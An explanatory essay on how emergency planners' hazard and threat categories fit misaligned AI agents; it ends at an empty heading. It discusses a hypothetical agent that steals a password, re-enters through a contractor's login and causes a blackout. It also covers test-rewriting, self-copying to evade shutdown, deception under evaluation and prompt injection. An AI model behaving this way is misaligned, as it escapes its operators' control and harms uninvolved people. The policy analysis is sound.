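# Autonomous AI Misbehavior and the Hazard–Threat Division in Emergency Planning

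## What do emergency planners mean by a hazard and a threat?

Emergency planning is the work governments, utilities and local services do in advance to reduce the damage from disasters. Planners sort possible disasters by cause. A hazard is an unintended source of harm, such as a flood, an epidemic or a chemical leak. A threat involves someone who intends the harm, such as a terrorist, a criminal gang or a hostile state. Planners use different methods to estimate the two, and the label helps determine which agency leads and what powers it has.

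AI agents are hard to sort this way. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task over many steps, often with access to a web browser, a command line or somebody's login details. It can break the limits its operator set without anyone telling it to. If one does so and damages a hospital or a power company with no connection to the operator, responders will want to know whether they face a malfunction or an attack, and there is a decent case for either answer. Whose plan covers the event depends first on the official meanings of "hazard" and "threat", and official usage is less clear-cut than the distinction above.

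### Where the United States draws the line

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) gives American states, tribes and cities a standard way to list the dangers they might face. The current instructions are in FEMA's *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment (THIRA) and Stakeholder Preparedness Review* (2018), the third edition of what planners usually cite as Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 201. FEMA's page on the *National Risk and Capability Assessment* names that edition as its guidance. A February 2026 FEMA notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, proposed extending the reporting that goes with it, so the method is still in use.

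The guide sorts threats and hazards into three groups. Natural hazards are acts of nature, such as hurricanes and earthquakes. Technological hazards are accidents or failures of systems and structures, such as dam breaches and releases of toxic chemicals. Human-caused incidents are the intentional actions of an adversary, such as armed assaults and cyberattacks. The name "human-caused" is a poor one, because the group includes only events that an adversary intended. If a train derails because its driver fell asleep, a person caused the derailment, but a planner would still class it as a technological hazard.

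Software failure is a small part of this scheme. *Identifying Technological Hazards*, a FEMA training page, lists "communications and/or computer database failure" between airplane crashes and dam failures. The same page attributes technological hazards to accidents, infrastructure failures "or certain human activities", which leaves the boundary of the group somewhat unclear. FEMA also does not always separate the three groups. For the 2019 national assessment, its staff drew up a preliminary list of 59 threats and hazards from existing response plans and academic studies, then consulted subject-matter experts and picked the nine scenarios that would most challenge the country's capabilities (FEMA, 2020). The agency describes the nine as "both natural and human-caused incidents" and does not mention technological failure separately.

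### Where Britain draws it

The British government publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks facing the country. The first edition came out in 2008. The current edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on July 14, 2026, eighteen months after *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), which was the first to draw on rolling reassessment of the risks. The current edition covers 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

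*About the National Risk Register*, from the UK Cabinet Office, distinguishes non-malicious risks, such as accidents and natural hazards, from malicious threats by people who seek to do harm. Another British government document, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025*, defines a threat as "a malicious risk involving an actor with intent". FEMA's natural and technological hazards are therefore both non-malicious risks in the British scheme, and its human-caused incidents are malicious ones. FEMA uses three categories and the British government uses two, but both use intent to separate hazards from threats.

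Planners distinguish hazards from threats by their cause, not by the kind of damage they do. The 2026 register has three separate entries for trouble with services from space: deliberate disruption, accidental disruption and severe space weather. A ship that loses its satellite positioning has the same problem in all three cases. The British planners list them separately because they estimate the chance of a solar storm and the chance of sabotage in quite different ways.

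Officials do not use these meanings consistently. In the 2026 guide, the UK government warns that heavy snow poses "a significant threat to human welfare". In the document with the strict definition, it says that generative AI lets potentially anyone pose a threat "through malicious use, misuse or mishap", though a mishap involves no intent. A wiki hosted by Fraunhofer, the German research organization, collects conflicting official definitions. One defines a threat as an entity with the motivation, intention and capability to commit a malicious act, while NATO's civil emergency planners include any event that could disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure, even an accident.

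The *Words into Action guideline* from UNDRR, the UN's office for disaster risk reduction, defines a "man-made hazard" as one that human activities and choices bring about. The term includes technological hazards but excludes armed conflict, so it covers nearly the opposite of what FEMA calls "human-caused," even though the two terms sound like synonyms.

The 2010 edition of the US Department of Homeland Security's *Risk Lexicon* distinguished threats from hazards by whether they are directed at a person, asset or place. Direction and intent usually go together, since people who aim at a target normally mean to hit it, but a machine can single out a target without anyone having meant it to. The current categories on both sides of the Atlantic are based on intent instead.

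### How planners estimate a hazard

For hazards the raw material is frequency. Many rivers have gauge records that go back a century or so, and from the yearly peaks a hydrologist can estimate the chance that the water will exceed a given height in any one year. A "hundred-year flood" is simply a flood with a 1% chance each year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in *n* years is

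1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the yearly chance. Over thirty years that comes to about 26% for the hundred-year flood, which tends to surprise people who bought the house on the strength of the name.

Physical models then estimate severity. One model converts the height of the river into a map of water depths, and another uses those depths to estimate building damage and road closures. When few past events are on record, as with dam failures, engineers estimate the failure rate of the whole structure from the known failure rates of its parts. In each case, the planner gets a set of frequencies paired with severities and can combine them into an expected loss per year.

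All this depends on the source of harm behaving much as it did in the record, or changing in a way that somebody can model. A warming climate makes past floods a less reliable guide to future ones, but hydrologists can model the change. Floodwater crosses a levee at its low points because of physics, not because the river searched for them, so an engineer can work out in advance where it will go.

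### How planners estimate a threat

Planners have much less data on past attacks than on past hazards, and attackers can learn from earlier attacks, so analysts reason about the attacker. In the *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), the Cabinet Office explains that assessors weigh the intent of malicious actors against their capability and the vulnerability of their likely targets. For an attack on a reservoir, intent is whether anyone wants to poison it, capability is whether they could get the poison and reach the water, and vulnerability is whether the fences, guards and treatment works would fail to stop them. Assessors combine data and expert judgment on all three into a single percentage.

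Assessors express that percentage using the yardstick of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which ties fixed phrases to ranges of probability so that "unlikely" means the same thing in every report. In the version that the UK government printed with its paper on generative AI, "remote chance" covers everything up to 5%, "highly unlikely" covers 10% to 20%, and "almost certain" begins at 95%. The scale suits an analyst who must tell a minister whether something will probably happen, but it is less precise at low probabilities, where most disasters fall. The three lowest of the register's five likelihood scores all lie within "remote chance".

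American planners often write the threat side as a formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the usual reading of the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability that someone attempts an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. In an invented example, two fuel depots each have a 5% yearly chance of an attempted attack, a 50% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a loss of $200 million if it does. The risk at each depot is 0.05 × 0.5 × $200 million, or $5 million a year, and the risk for both is $10 million a year.

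Now the owner puts better fences round the first depot and cuts the chance of success there to 10%. If the attackers don't change their plans, the risk at that depot falls to $1 million and the total falls to $6 million. But the attackers can see the fences. If they drop the first depot and make all their attempts at the second, the chance of an attempt there doubles to 10%, the risk there doubles to $10 million, and the total is back where it started. The $6 million estimate depended on the assumption that the chance of an attempt at each depot would stay the same when the owner changed the chance of success.

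A committee of the US National Research Council made this criticism in its 2010 review of the Department of Homeland Security's risk methods. It accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as the components of risk but judged simply multiplying them inadequate for terrorism, because the three are not independent in that case. Emergency planners call a source of harm adaptive when it changes its behavior in response to measures against it. Adaptation is the practical reason for a separate method. If attackers never reacted, planners could count attacks as they count floods, without considering intent.

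### One chart, two periods

The British register plots hazards and threats on one chart by likelihood and impact, so that a minister can compare a flood with a bombing. To allow this, assessors describe each risk as a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of the event excluding highly unlikely extremes. In the 2026 edition, the river flooding scenario is a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The pandemic scenario is a new disease that makes up to half the population ill. Each likelihood score is for the scenario, not for any flood or outbreak, which is one reason the scores look low to newcomers.

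There are five scores for likelihood. A 1 means a chance below 0.2%, a 2 means 0.2% to 1%, a 3 means 1% to 5%, a 4 means 5% to 25%, and a 5 means anything higher. Each band reaches roughly five times as high as the one before. The register's authors score impact on seven dimensions, among them deaths and injuries, economic damage and the loss of essential services, and combine these into a second score from 1 to 5. They do this in the same way for every acute risk, whether malicious or not. (Acute risks are discrete events that call for an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks, lasting pressures that build over years, by a separate process, and it counts the evolving impact of AI among them.)

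The distinction between malicious and non-malicious risks therefore affects only the likelihood axis, where it changes both the method and the period of assessment. The UK government assesses the likelihood of non-malicious risks over the next five years and of malicious risks over the next two because, as it explains in the 2026 guide, malicious threats can change much more quickly. The five-year period dates from the 2023 edition, when the Cabinet Office lengthened it on the grounds that assessors could judge accidents and natural hazards with confidence that far ahead.

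Both reasons are sensible, but using different periods makes the scores hard to compare. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has a 9.6% chance of happening at least once in five years, which earns a 4, but just under a 4% chance over two years, which earns a 3. Its score therefore drops by one if the assessors reclassify it from accident to attack. Events with the same score can also have different yearly chances. The 2026 chart puts sabotage, accident and solar storm in the same box for space services, but the sabotage entry covers two years and the others cover five, so its score implies a yearly chance about two and a half times as high.

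A planner who knows the method can quickly correct for this. But an event has no likelihood score until somebody decides whether it is a hazard or a threat. Anyone adding a new danger must first decide whether there is an actor with intent, then choose the method and time period to match.

The American process puts less weight on probability. In its national assessment, FEMA asks in turn which threats and hazards could occur, what impacts they would have, and what capabilities the country would need to manage them. The result is a target, such as the number of people a region must be able to shelter, which largely leaves out the cause of the emergency. British planners do something similar when they prepare for the consequences that many emergencies share, an approach called all-hazards planning.

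### How the two halves came about

The division is partly historical. In the United States, President Truman signed the Disaster Relief Act of September 1950, which let the federal government help states after floods and storms, and the Federal Civil Defense Act of January 1951, which was meant to prepare the population for Soviet bombs. Disaster relief developed among engineers, meteorologists and insurers, who worked from records of past disasters, while civil defense developed among soldiers and intelligence officers, who studied an enemy. President Carter brought many of the programs together when he created FEMA in 1979, but the two traditions remained distinct in many ways.

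The attacks of September 11, 2001 shifted emergency planning toward threats. In 2003 FEMA lost its independence and became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, whose top priority was terrorism. The poor response to Hurricane Katrina two years later persuaded many people that the shift had gone too far, and the current American method came from the effort to bring hazards and threats back together. In the 2012 toolkit to its *Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment Guide*, FEMA cited *Perspective on Preparedness*, a task force's September 2010 report to Congress. The task force recommended that all levels of government be able to identify both natural and man-made risks, and suggested existing state processes for hazard mitigation as a possible model. Two months after the report, FEMA's guide to writing emergency plans listed threats alongside hazards as priorities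 to consider. Planners combined the two lists but left the reasoning behind each largely unchanged.

### Misalignment, uninstructed action and loss of control

Three AI safety terms describe what can go wrong with an AI agent when no outsider is to blame, and people often confuse them.

A misaligned AI system is one whose behavior serves aims that its developer and operator did not intend. These aims can be mundane. Developers train AI models partly by rewarding good results, and a coding model rewarded for passing tests may learn to rewrite the tests when the program itself is hard to fix. Nobody asked for this behavior, but the training happened to favor it. Misalignment is a property of the system, and it can persist for a long time without causing damage, for example because the system never gets access to anything important.

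An uninstructed action is an event in which an AI system does something that neither its operator nor any attacker directed it to do. It can result from misalignment or from plain error, as when an agent told to free up storage space deletes the only backup because it mistook the folder for clutter. The mention of an attacker excludes hijacking. Criminals can plant instructions in a web page or an email for an agent to read and obey, a technique that security specialists call prompt injection. If an agent raids a company's files on such instructions, the raid is a threat in the ordinary sense, because a person intended it.

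Loss of control is the most serious of the three terms and should be the least used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment for governments led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. By that standard, an agent that wipes a customer database has not caused a loss of control if the operator can cancel its access a minute later, even if the damage is severe. An agent that copied itself to rented machines in several countries, and restarted from one copy each time someone shut down another, would be a much stronger candidate. Reasonable people will disagree about many cases between these two, because "extremely costly" is a matter of judgment and the cost may only become clear after several days of trying to regain control.

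Most uninstructed actions will do no more than embarrass the operator and require restoring a backup. Emergency planners would be concerned only with those that reach other people's systems and keep going. For the first hours, the victim of such an action may see exactly what the victim of a hijacked agent sees: stolen credentials in use, files leaving the network and an intruder who tries another way in when the first is blocked.

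## Why does a misaligned AI system fit neither?

In a hypothetical case, a power company gives an AI agent the job of cutting the cost of running its network. The agent's login lets it read meter data and recommend settings, which only engineers may apply. It finds an engineer's password in an old maintenance file and starts applying the settings itself. The security team notices and cancels the password. The agent resumes its task, gets in again through a contractor's system, and changes a relay setting, which blacks out part of a town.

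Such a system arguably fits neither category because it is a hazard by origin but behaves like a threat. The trouble began as a failure. Perhaps the developer trained the system badly or the operator set it up carelessly, but no person wanted a blackout, so by origin the event belongs with dam breaches and chemical leaks. Unlike a dam breach or a chemical leak, however, the system found another route when somebody blocked it. Planners developed their threat methods for sources of harm that adapt in this way.

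An official can always classify the blackout as a hazard or a threat, but each category comes with its own method of estimating risk, and both methods need inputs that are missing for a misaligned AI system. This argument applies only to systems that continue after someone obstructs them, as AI agents did in some of the 2026 intrusions. An agent that makes a mistake and then stops has caused an ordinary technological accident.

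### Definitions by origin and by conduct

Published definitions already disagree along these lines. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the policy research organization RAND, introduce loss of control as one class of "unintended failures", a term that fits a hazard. *Risk Areas*, a web summary of a report on the safety of advanced AI, counts harm that a system causes without realizing it as a mistake, and defines misalignment as taking actions that the system knows its developer did not intend. According to this summary, the main source of risk under misalignment is that "the AI is an adversary". The power company's agent is therefore a failure in the first scheme and may be an adversary in the second, depending on what it knew about its developer's wishes. That would be hard to establish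 even about a human employee.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) traces disagreements of this kind to three traditions that all use the word "safety". Accident specialists study brittle parts and complex systems, security specialists study human attackers, and a third group worries that highly capable systems will become difficult to control. The report adds that if AI may become an actor, frameworks for ordinary misuse start to look incomplete. It does not endorse any one forecast of how autonomous AI will become, so it is not predicting that AI will become an actor.

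Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes the best case for sorting threats by conduct in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He argues that once AI systems work as agents, a person misuses one by telling it to act on its own, and what follows looks much the same as when a misaligned system acts without being told. He doubts that the difference in how the two begin should be the main basis for dividing up threats. He is probably right for a security team in the middle of an intrusion, but the origin matters a good deal to a planner estimating how often intrusions will happen, because criminal misuse and training errors occur at different rates and for different reasons.

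In York University's *We need to prepare for the public safety hazards* (2023), Ali Asgary, who teaches disaster and emergency management in Toronto, began with two classes of AI hazard. Unintentional hazards come from human error or technological failure, and intentional ones come from people who use AI to do harm. He judged these two classes insufficient and added a third for AI "overtaking human control and decision-making", which either an intentional or an unintentional act might trigger. He defined this class by what happens and left its origin open. In this short opinion piece, he wanted governments to put AI into their risk matrices, which score each danger by frequency and consequence, but he did not explain how they would estimate the frequency of the third class.

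### Estimating it as a hazard

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) explains that flood analysts use the same three terms as terrorism analysts. The threat term is the frequency of floods, which analysts estimate from gauge records and geological traces of older floods. The vulnerability term is the chance that the levees fail at a given flow, and the consequence term is the damage if they do.

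Planners have almost no data for estimating the threat term for a misaligned AI system. Agents with access to other people's computers are only a few years old, and the agent a company runs this year may have a different model, tools and permissions from last year's. When the record for one river is short, analysts use records from similar rivers. The closest equivalent for AI is test results, since a developer can run a model thousands of times and count how often it breaks a limit. But the Federation of American Scientists warns that success on one hard programming task does not guarantee that a model will complete a very similar one, and that some models behave differently during evaluations than in real use, so the test results may not match how often a model breaks limits in real use.

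The vulnerability term has a different problem. Some New Orleans levees collapsed during Hurricane Katrina at water levels below those they were designed for, because the soil under them was weaker than anticipated. That was a serious mistake, but engineers have well-tested theories of soil. They have no comparable theory of what a large AI model will do under pressure. Even its developers find its internal workings hard to interpret, so it's difficult to predict how it will behave in an unfamiliar setting. Strengthening one levee also doesn't change the water that the next one faces, whereas an agent looking for a way in may arrive at a weak point because someone strengthened the others.

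The consequence term needs almost no change. A town without electricity for a day suffers much the same losses whatever caused the blackout, so planners can estimate those losses with the models they already have.

Missing records would not be enough to take the AI system out of the hazard class. The National Research Council gives the example of a large earthquake in California that could break many kilometers of old levees in the delta of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers. Seawater would flow in and might contaminate the source of 60% of the Los Angeles region's fresh water, and in a bad year the supply could stop for nine months. Nothing like it has happened, so analysts lack adequate historical data, and the committee compares the task to estimating the risk of terrorism. The earthquake is still classed as a hazard, though. Analysts can work out how the shaking would damage the levees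 and let in salt water, because the fault's location does not depend on which levees engineers have repaired.

### Estimating it as a threat

British assessors estimate the likelihood of an attack from intent, capability and vulnerability. An AI system's capability is relatively easy to assess, perhaps easier than a terrorist's, because developers can test what a model can do before anyone uses it. Its intent is harder to assess because analysts usually infer intent from what they know about people.

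Threat assessments start from motive. An analyst who follows a terrorist group knows roughly what the group wants, even when its next target is secret. For planning purposes, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) assumes that scientists may be unable to understand or determine the goals of the most powerful AI agents. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an AI system that mostly behaves like a helpful assistant sometimes takes steps to deceive people or to hack its own data center, for no apparent reason. The evaluators do not believe they could tell if it were lying. The scenario is meant for testing government plans, and the paper presents it as plausible, not as a forecast. An intelligence assessment of such a system would have to leave its motive blank.

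A misaligned AI system is also hard to identify. Investigators can trace a human suspect through a name, history, associates or bank account. A single AI model may run as thousands of copies for different customers, with nearly all of the copies doing nothing wrong, so identifying the model narrows the search but doesn't show which copy was responsible.

Deterrence matters in security but, as *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) points out, it plays no role in risk assessment for safety systems. Attackers weigh the chance of failure and arrest, so a government can sometimes reduce the threat just by showing how good its defenses are. Nobody knows whether a misaligned AI system would respond to anything similar. It does not fear prison. The prospect of shutdown might influence a system that has to keep running to finish its task, but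 possibly by giving it a reason to hide what it is doing. Laws that deter the company running the system are worthwhile because they can help prevent the problem, but they do nothing once the system is out of control.

Intelligence on intentions would normally fill some of these gaps, but it is patchy even for terrorists. The National Research Council found that reports rarely identify the attacker, the target, the technique and the timing, so analysts have to piece fragments together. For AI, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes seven warning indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception. Developers have one advantage over spy agencies, because they can read the system's logs and run it again under different conditions. But observers see only deception that is not very good, so a clean record is weak evidence that a capable system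 is safe.

### The trouble with the formula

Even if analysts somehow obtained all of this, they would still have to combine it. The American formula, risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, gives wrong results for a source that adapts, because protecting one target can change the threat to another. In the fuel depot example, better fences at one depot changed the chance of an attack at the other.

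The objection is older than the formula's use in homeland security. In 1976 Norman Rasmussen, who had led a major American study of reactor accidents, warned that the study treated failures as basically random and that this would not hold for deliberate human action. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) describes further defects. The risks calculated for separate targets cannot be added to get the total risk, and officials cannot use the formula's scores to work out the best way to divide a budget.

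Ezell and colleagues disagreed, arguing that estimating the probability of an attack is not fundamentally different from estimating that of a natural event or an engineering failure, since each estimate depends on what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox replied with counterexamples. In one, the defender's experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who understands the ranking skips the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to succeed. He carries out the third, which makes the ranking wrong because he used it to choose his attack.

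Another of their examples doesn't require the attacker to know anything about the defender's analysis. He can attack city A, with a 30% chance of success, or city B, with a 60% chance, and a success kills a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 in either place. Since B is the better bet for the attacker, the usual analysis says to protect B. Now let the attacker investigate B beforehand and find out for certain whether the attack would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and he goes ahead. Otherwise he turns to A and takes his 30% chance there. The expected number of lives saved is

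heavy protection at B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

light protection at both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The better choice depends on what the attacker can learn before acting, and the defender's probabilities don't reflect this. An AI agent that scans a network before choosing a way in resembles this attacker, and it can scan much faster than a person.

Cox recommends a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then chooses the defense that leaves the least damage. The National Research Council recommended exploring models of this kind. Neither was writing about AI, and the approach is hard to apply here because the defender has to know what the attacker is trying to achieve. It is usually safe to assume that terrorists want the damage, but for the power company's agent the damage was a by-product. A defender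 who assumed the agent wanted the worst possible blackout would guard the biggest substations, even though the agent would go wherever its task took it.

### Two substations

A small calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose two substations each face a 5% yearly chance of a loss of 100 units, so the expected yearly loss is 5 at each and 10 for the pair. The owner can afford to protect one, which halves the risk there.

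If the source is a storm, the expected loss falls to 2.5 + 5 = 7.5, because the storm does not adapt to the new equipment.

The result is different if the source is an attacker who has a 10% chance each year of making a single attempt. Before the owner protected one of the two sites, they were equally attractive, so each had a 5% chance of being attacked. Now the attacker goes to the unprotected one. The expected loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10, the same as before the owner paid for protection.

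Now let the source be a misaligned AI system that interferes with one of the substations with the same 10% yearly probability, and is equally likely to start at either. The protection stops half of the attempts at the first site, which comes to 2.5% a year. What matters is what the system does when it is stopped. If *s* is the share of stopped attempts that end in a loss at the other site instead, then

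expected loss = 7.5 + 2.5*s*

An agent that trips breakers because it misread a sensor doesn't need them tripped, so the episode ends once a safeguard blocks the command, and *s* is 0, as with a storm. But an agent that needs to take either of two substations out of service to complete its task will turn to the second if a safeguard blocks it from using the first. Then *s* is 1 and the loss is 10 again, as with the attacker.

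The result can be even worse. Suppose the agent's task specifically concerns the first substation, and the two substations share a control network. If the agent is blocked at the first, it gets in through the second and damages both. Each blocked attempt now causes a loss of 200, and the expected loss is 5 + 2.5 + 0.025 × 200 = 12.5. The owner would have done better to leave the first substation as it was.

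So the same equipment is worth 2.5 a year, nothing, or a negative amount, depending on whether the defended site obstructs the system's task. The site's owner may not know what that task is, or even that the system exists if it belongs to another company.

When a defender cannot pin down the probabilities, Brown and Cox's rule is to choose the option whose worst expected loss is smallest. Doing nothing gives an expected loss of 10 in every case, while protecting one site gives anything from 7.5 to 12.5, so under this rule the owner should keep the money or spend it on something else, such as separating the two control networks. The rule may be too cautious. An owner who thought the storm-like case nine times as likely as the worst one, and ignored the case in between, would expect a loss of 8 with protection and should buy it, but nobody has a good basis for that ratio.

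### Is it an ordinary accident?

Many engineers would simply call the blackout a technological accident. An online forum post headed *Proposal* argued for calling all risk from unaligned AI "accident risk", partly because society handles heavy machinery better than it handles AI. People don't accept a manufacturer's good intentions, or one expert's brilliant safety plan, as enough to make a machine safe.

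The accident view also has a serious technical version. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a technique engineers use for safety-critical systems, to AI. Older techniques add up the failure rates of parts. With this one, an analyst asks which control actions (a command, a check, a shutdown) could be missing, wrong or late, and what would make them so, which doesn't require a record of how often failures occur. An analyst could list "the agent finds another login" as one way that cancelling a password fails to work.

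Some hazards adapt. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, and influenza viruses mutate in ways that make vaccines less effective, yet planners rightly class epidemics as hazards. Adaptation alone therefore cannot turn a hazard into a threat.

Much of this is persuasive for the period before anything goes wrong, because testing, inspection and licensing are accident measures and suit a danger that starts as a defect. The accident label fits less well once the event is under way. Pathogens adapt through mutation and selection over many infections, which epidemiologists can track and to some extent forecast. The agent switched to a contractor's login within a single task after its password was cancelled. A response team used to faults like a leaking valve, which usually needs no more attention once it is shut, would have treated the cancelled password as the end of the incident. The technique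 for finding causes also doesn't give planners a likelihood, which they need for a risk register.

David Krueger, an AI researcher, objects to the word "accident" for another reason. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, he argues that it suggests an unpredictable effect, when the risk is painfully obvious and people accept it for personal gain. He also rejects "misuse" because it suggests that somebody wanted the disaster. He is writing about the destruction of humanity, but the point also applies to a power company that gave an agent more access than was sensible. His argument doesn't change the label, since planners already count a reckless or sleepy train driver as a hazard. But somebody can be very much to blame for harm that nobody intended, and penalties can do some good.

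### Is it an insider or a hacker?

An AI agent that has a valid login and exceeds its instructions looks a lot like a corrupt employee. If it loses that login and finds another, it looks like a hacker. Wasil and colleagues list loss of control as a national security threat, alongside a foreign actor stealing a powerful model and someone using a public model to develop biological weapons. Companies already have procedures for insiders and intruders, so perhaps they don't need new ones for AI agents.

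For the first few hours, the response is nearly the same whether the intruder is a person or a program. The security team can cancel logins, disconnect machines and save the records without knowing the intruder's motive.

The agent differs from a human intruder in how the team can predict it and stop it for good. An employee who steals data usually has a motive, such as debt, a grudge or a paymaster abroad, which investigators can use to predict his next move. Arresting him will normally end the theft. No one can arrest the agent, but the company responsible for it is likely to be on the responders' side. The power company wants its agent stopped as much as the town does, and it can hand over the agent's instructions and a log of its actions, which is the kind of help police seldom get from a burglar's employer.

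The agent's fault may also lie in the model, in which case every other customer who runs that model has the same fault. The sensible response is then something like a recall of a defective car part, which is a hazard measure with no real counterpart in the pursuit of one criminal. The Federation of American Scientists observes that the line between threat and vulnerability can blur in tightly connected systems. The agent is a good example because it was both the intruder and a weakness that the company itself had installed.

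### Does it intend anything?

The remaining reply is that a program has no mind and so intends nothing. On this view, an assessor looking for an actor with intent will not find one, and the blackout is still a hazard, however cleverly the program behaved.

Philosophers disagree about when it makes sense to say that a thing has intentions. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs and desires when that is the best way to predict its behavior. Someone playing against a chess computer predicts its moves by supposing that it wants to win and knows the rules; tracing its circuits would not help. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle objected that by such standards, water running downhill is trying to reach the bottom by the easiest path. He held that only conscious beings really have intentions, and that talk about the aims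 of other things is figurative.

A planner does not have to settle whether an AI system's intent is real or only apparent. Hydraulics predicts where floodwater will go without attributing goals to it, but the behavior of the power company's agent is easier to predict from its task than from any available description of its internal workings. Someone who knew it was trying to apply cheaper settings could guess that it would look for another login. A planning method built for adversaries will therefore anticipate the second intrusion, while one built for floods will not.

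Behavior can serve a goal without being malicious, but planners use the word "intent" for both. Michael Bratman separates them with a thought experiment in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). One pilot bombs a school to terrorize the enemy into surrender. Another bombs a weapons factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, but Bratman argues that only the first pilot intends them. If the children moved to another school, the first pilot would go after them, while the second would still bomb the factory.

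By that test the agent did not intend the blackout. If the town had switched to another supplier, the agent would not have gone after that supplier. It did intend to get a working login, since when it lost one it tried to get another. The agent could also intend harm as a means to its goal. If it locked the engineers out of their system because they kept interrupting it, it would intend the lockout without bearing them any ill will. The Federation of American Scientists reports a broader worry that a system with almost any sufficiently ambitious objective may have reasons to avoid shutdown and acquire resources. It describes the support for this as mainly conceptual, and an argument about what highly capable systems would tend to do is weak evidence about any particular system.

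Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats intent as only one of seven dimensions of AI risk. The other six are whether the AI succeeds or fails at what it attempts, whether a human or an AI causes the harm, how many agents take part, whether the causal path is linear, whether outsiders suffer, and whether the harm is direct or a knock-on effect. Chin marks biological and chemical weapons as intentional and a gradual loss of control as unintentional, but marks the intent behind a sudden loss of control as "variable" because the AI need only be competent enough to make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe, whether or not it is intentional. That scenario involves a superintelligent system and is far more extreme than a blackout in one town. Chin also acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

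The distinction between success and failure is probably more useful to a planner than the question of intent. In most technological accidents, a part fails to do its job. The agent did its job fairly well, but in a way nobody had approved. A planner who classifies the event as a "failure" may expect an incompetent opponent.

The closest human parallel to a misaligned AI agent is a copper thief who cuts a live cable to sell the metal and blacks out a neighborhood. Like the agent, he doesn't want the blackout, and he will move to another cable when someone guards the first. The police can cope with him because they expect more thefts when the price of copper rises, they know which scrap dealers to visit, and he knows he may go to jail. To forecast the agent's next move, an analyst would have to know its task and how it interprets that task. The developer's and operator's staff are best placed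 to find this out, so an emergency service would have to get the information from them.

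## Which agencies and emergency powers depend on the label?

An emergency service needs a company's cooperation or legal authority to get the logs of the power company's AI agent or to have the developer switch a model off. Companies will often cooperate. When they don't, or when somebody has to pay for the damage, it matters whether officials call the event an accident, a crime, an attack or a disaster, because each label brings different budgets and powers.

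Governments may be unprepared for a misaligned AI system in two ways. One is a missing trigger, where no law lets officials act because the event fails the test in the statute. The other is a missing lead, where officials have the power to act but nobody has decided which of them should use it. A legislature usually has to supply a trigger, while a president or prime minister can name a lead quickly. Both gaps exist in the United States and Britain, but the missing triggers are fewer and narrower than one might expect.

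### Disaster aid

The Stafford Act is the main law under which the federal government helps states pay for disasters. The text on GovInfo defines an "emergency" as any occasion on which the President judges that states and localities need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or lessen the threat of a catastrophe. The definition doesn't depend on the cause, so if the President thought the blacked-out town needed federal help, the blackout would qualify whether a storm, a saboteur or an AI agent had caused it.

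A "major disaster" is a narrower category. It covers natural catastrophes, such as hurricanes and earthquakes, and "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion", provided that the President finds the damage severe enough. AI misbehavior is not a natural catastrophe, so it can qualify only if it causes a fire, flood, or explosion. If the agent's relay setting overheats a transformer and the fire spreads through a neighborhood, the town is eligible. A flood would also count if an agent caused it by opening the gates of a dam. If hospitals lose power for a week and nothing burns, the town isn't eligible, even if more people die.

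The Act's older definition, which GovInfo reproduces in its notes, included the words "or other catastrophe", which would have covered the blackout without a fire. Congress removed those words in 1988.

The main difference between an emergency declaration and a major disaster declaration is money. *Stafford Act*, a FEMA training page, describes the aid for emergencies as more limited. Federal spending on one emergency is capped at $5 million unless the President decides that more is needed, and money to rebuild public facilities comes only with a major disaster declaration. In January 2016, after lead had contaminated the water in Flint, Michigan, the governor asked for a major disaster declaration. The Obama administration refused because the contamination was not a natural catastrophe, fire, flood or explosion, and declared an emergency instead. Flint received bottled water and filters,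 but the money to replace its pipes had to come from elsewhere.

Presidents can interpret the definition of a major disaster broadly. The Congressional Research Service considered whether it covers pandemics in *Would an Influenza Pandemic Qualify as a Major Disaster*, and in 2020 President Trump settled the question in practice by approving major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in every state. But a virus is natural, so the precedent is of limited help with a computer program.

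### Orders to a power company

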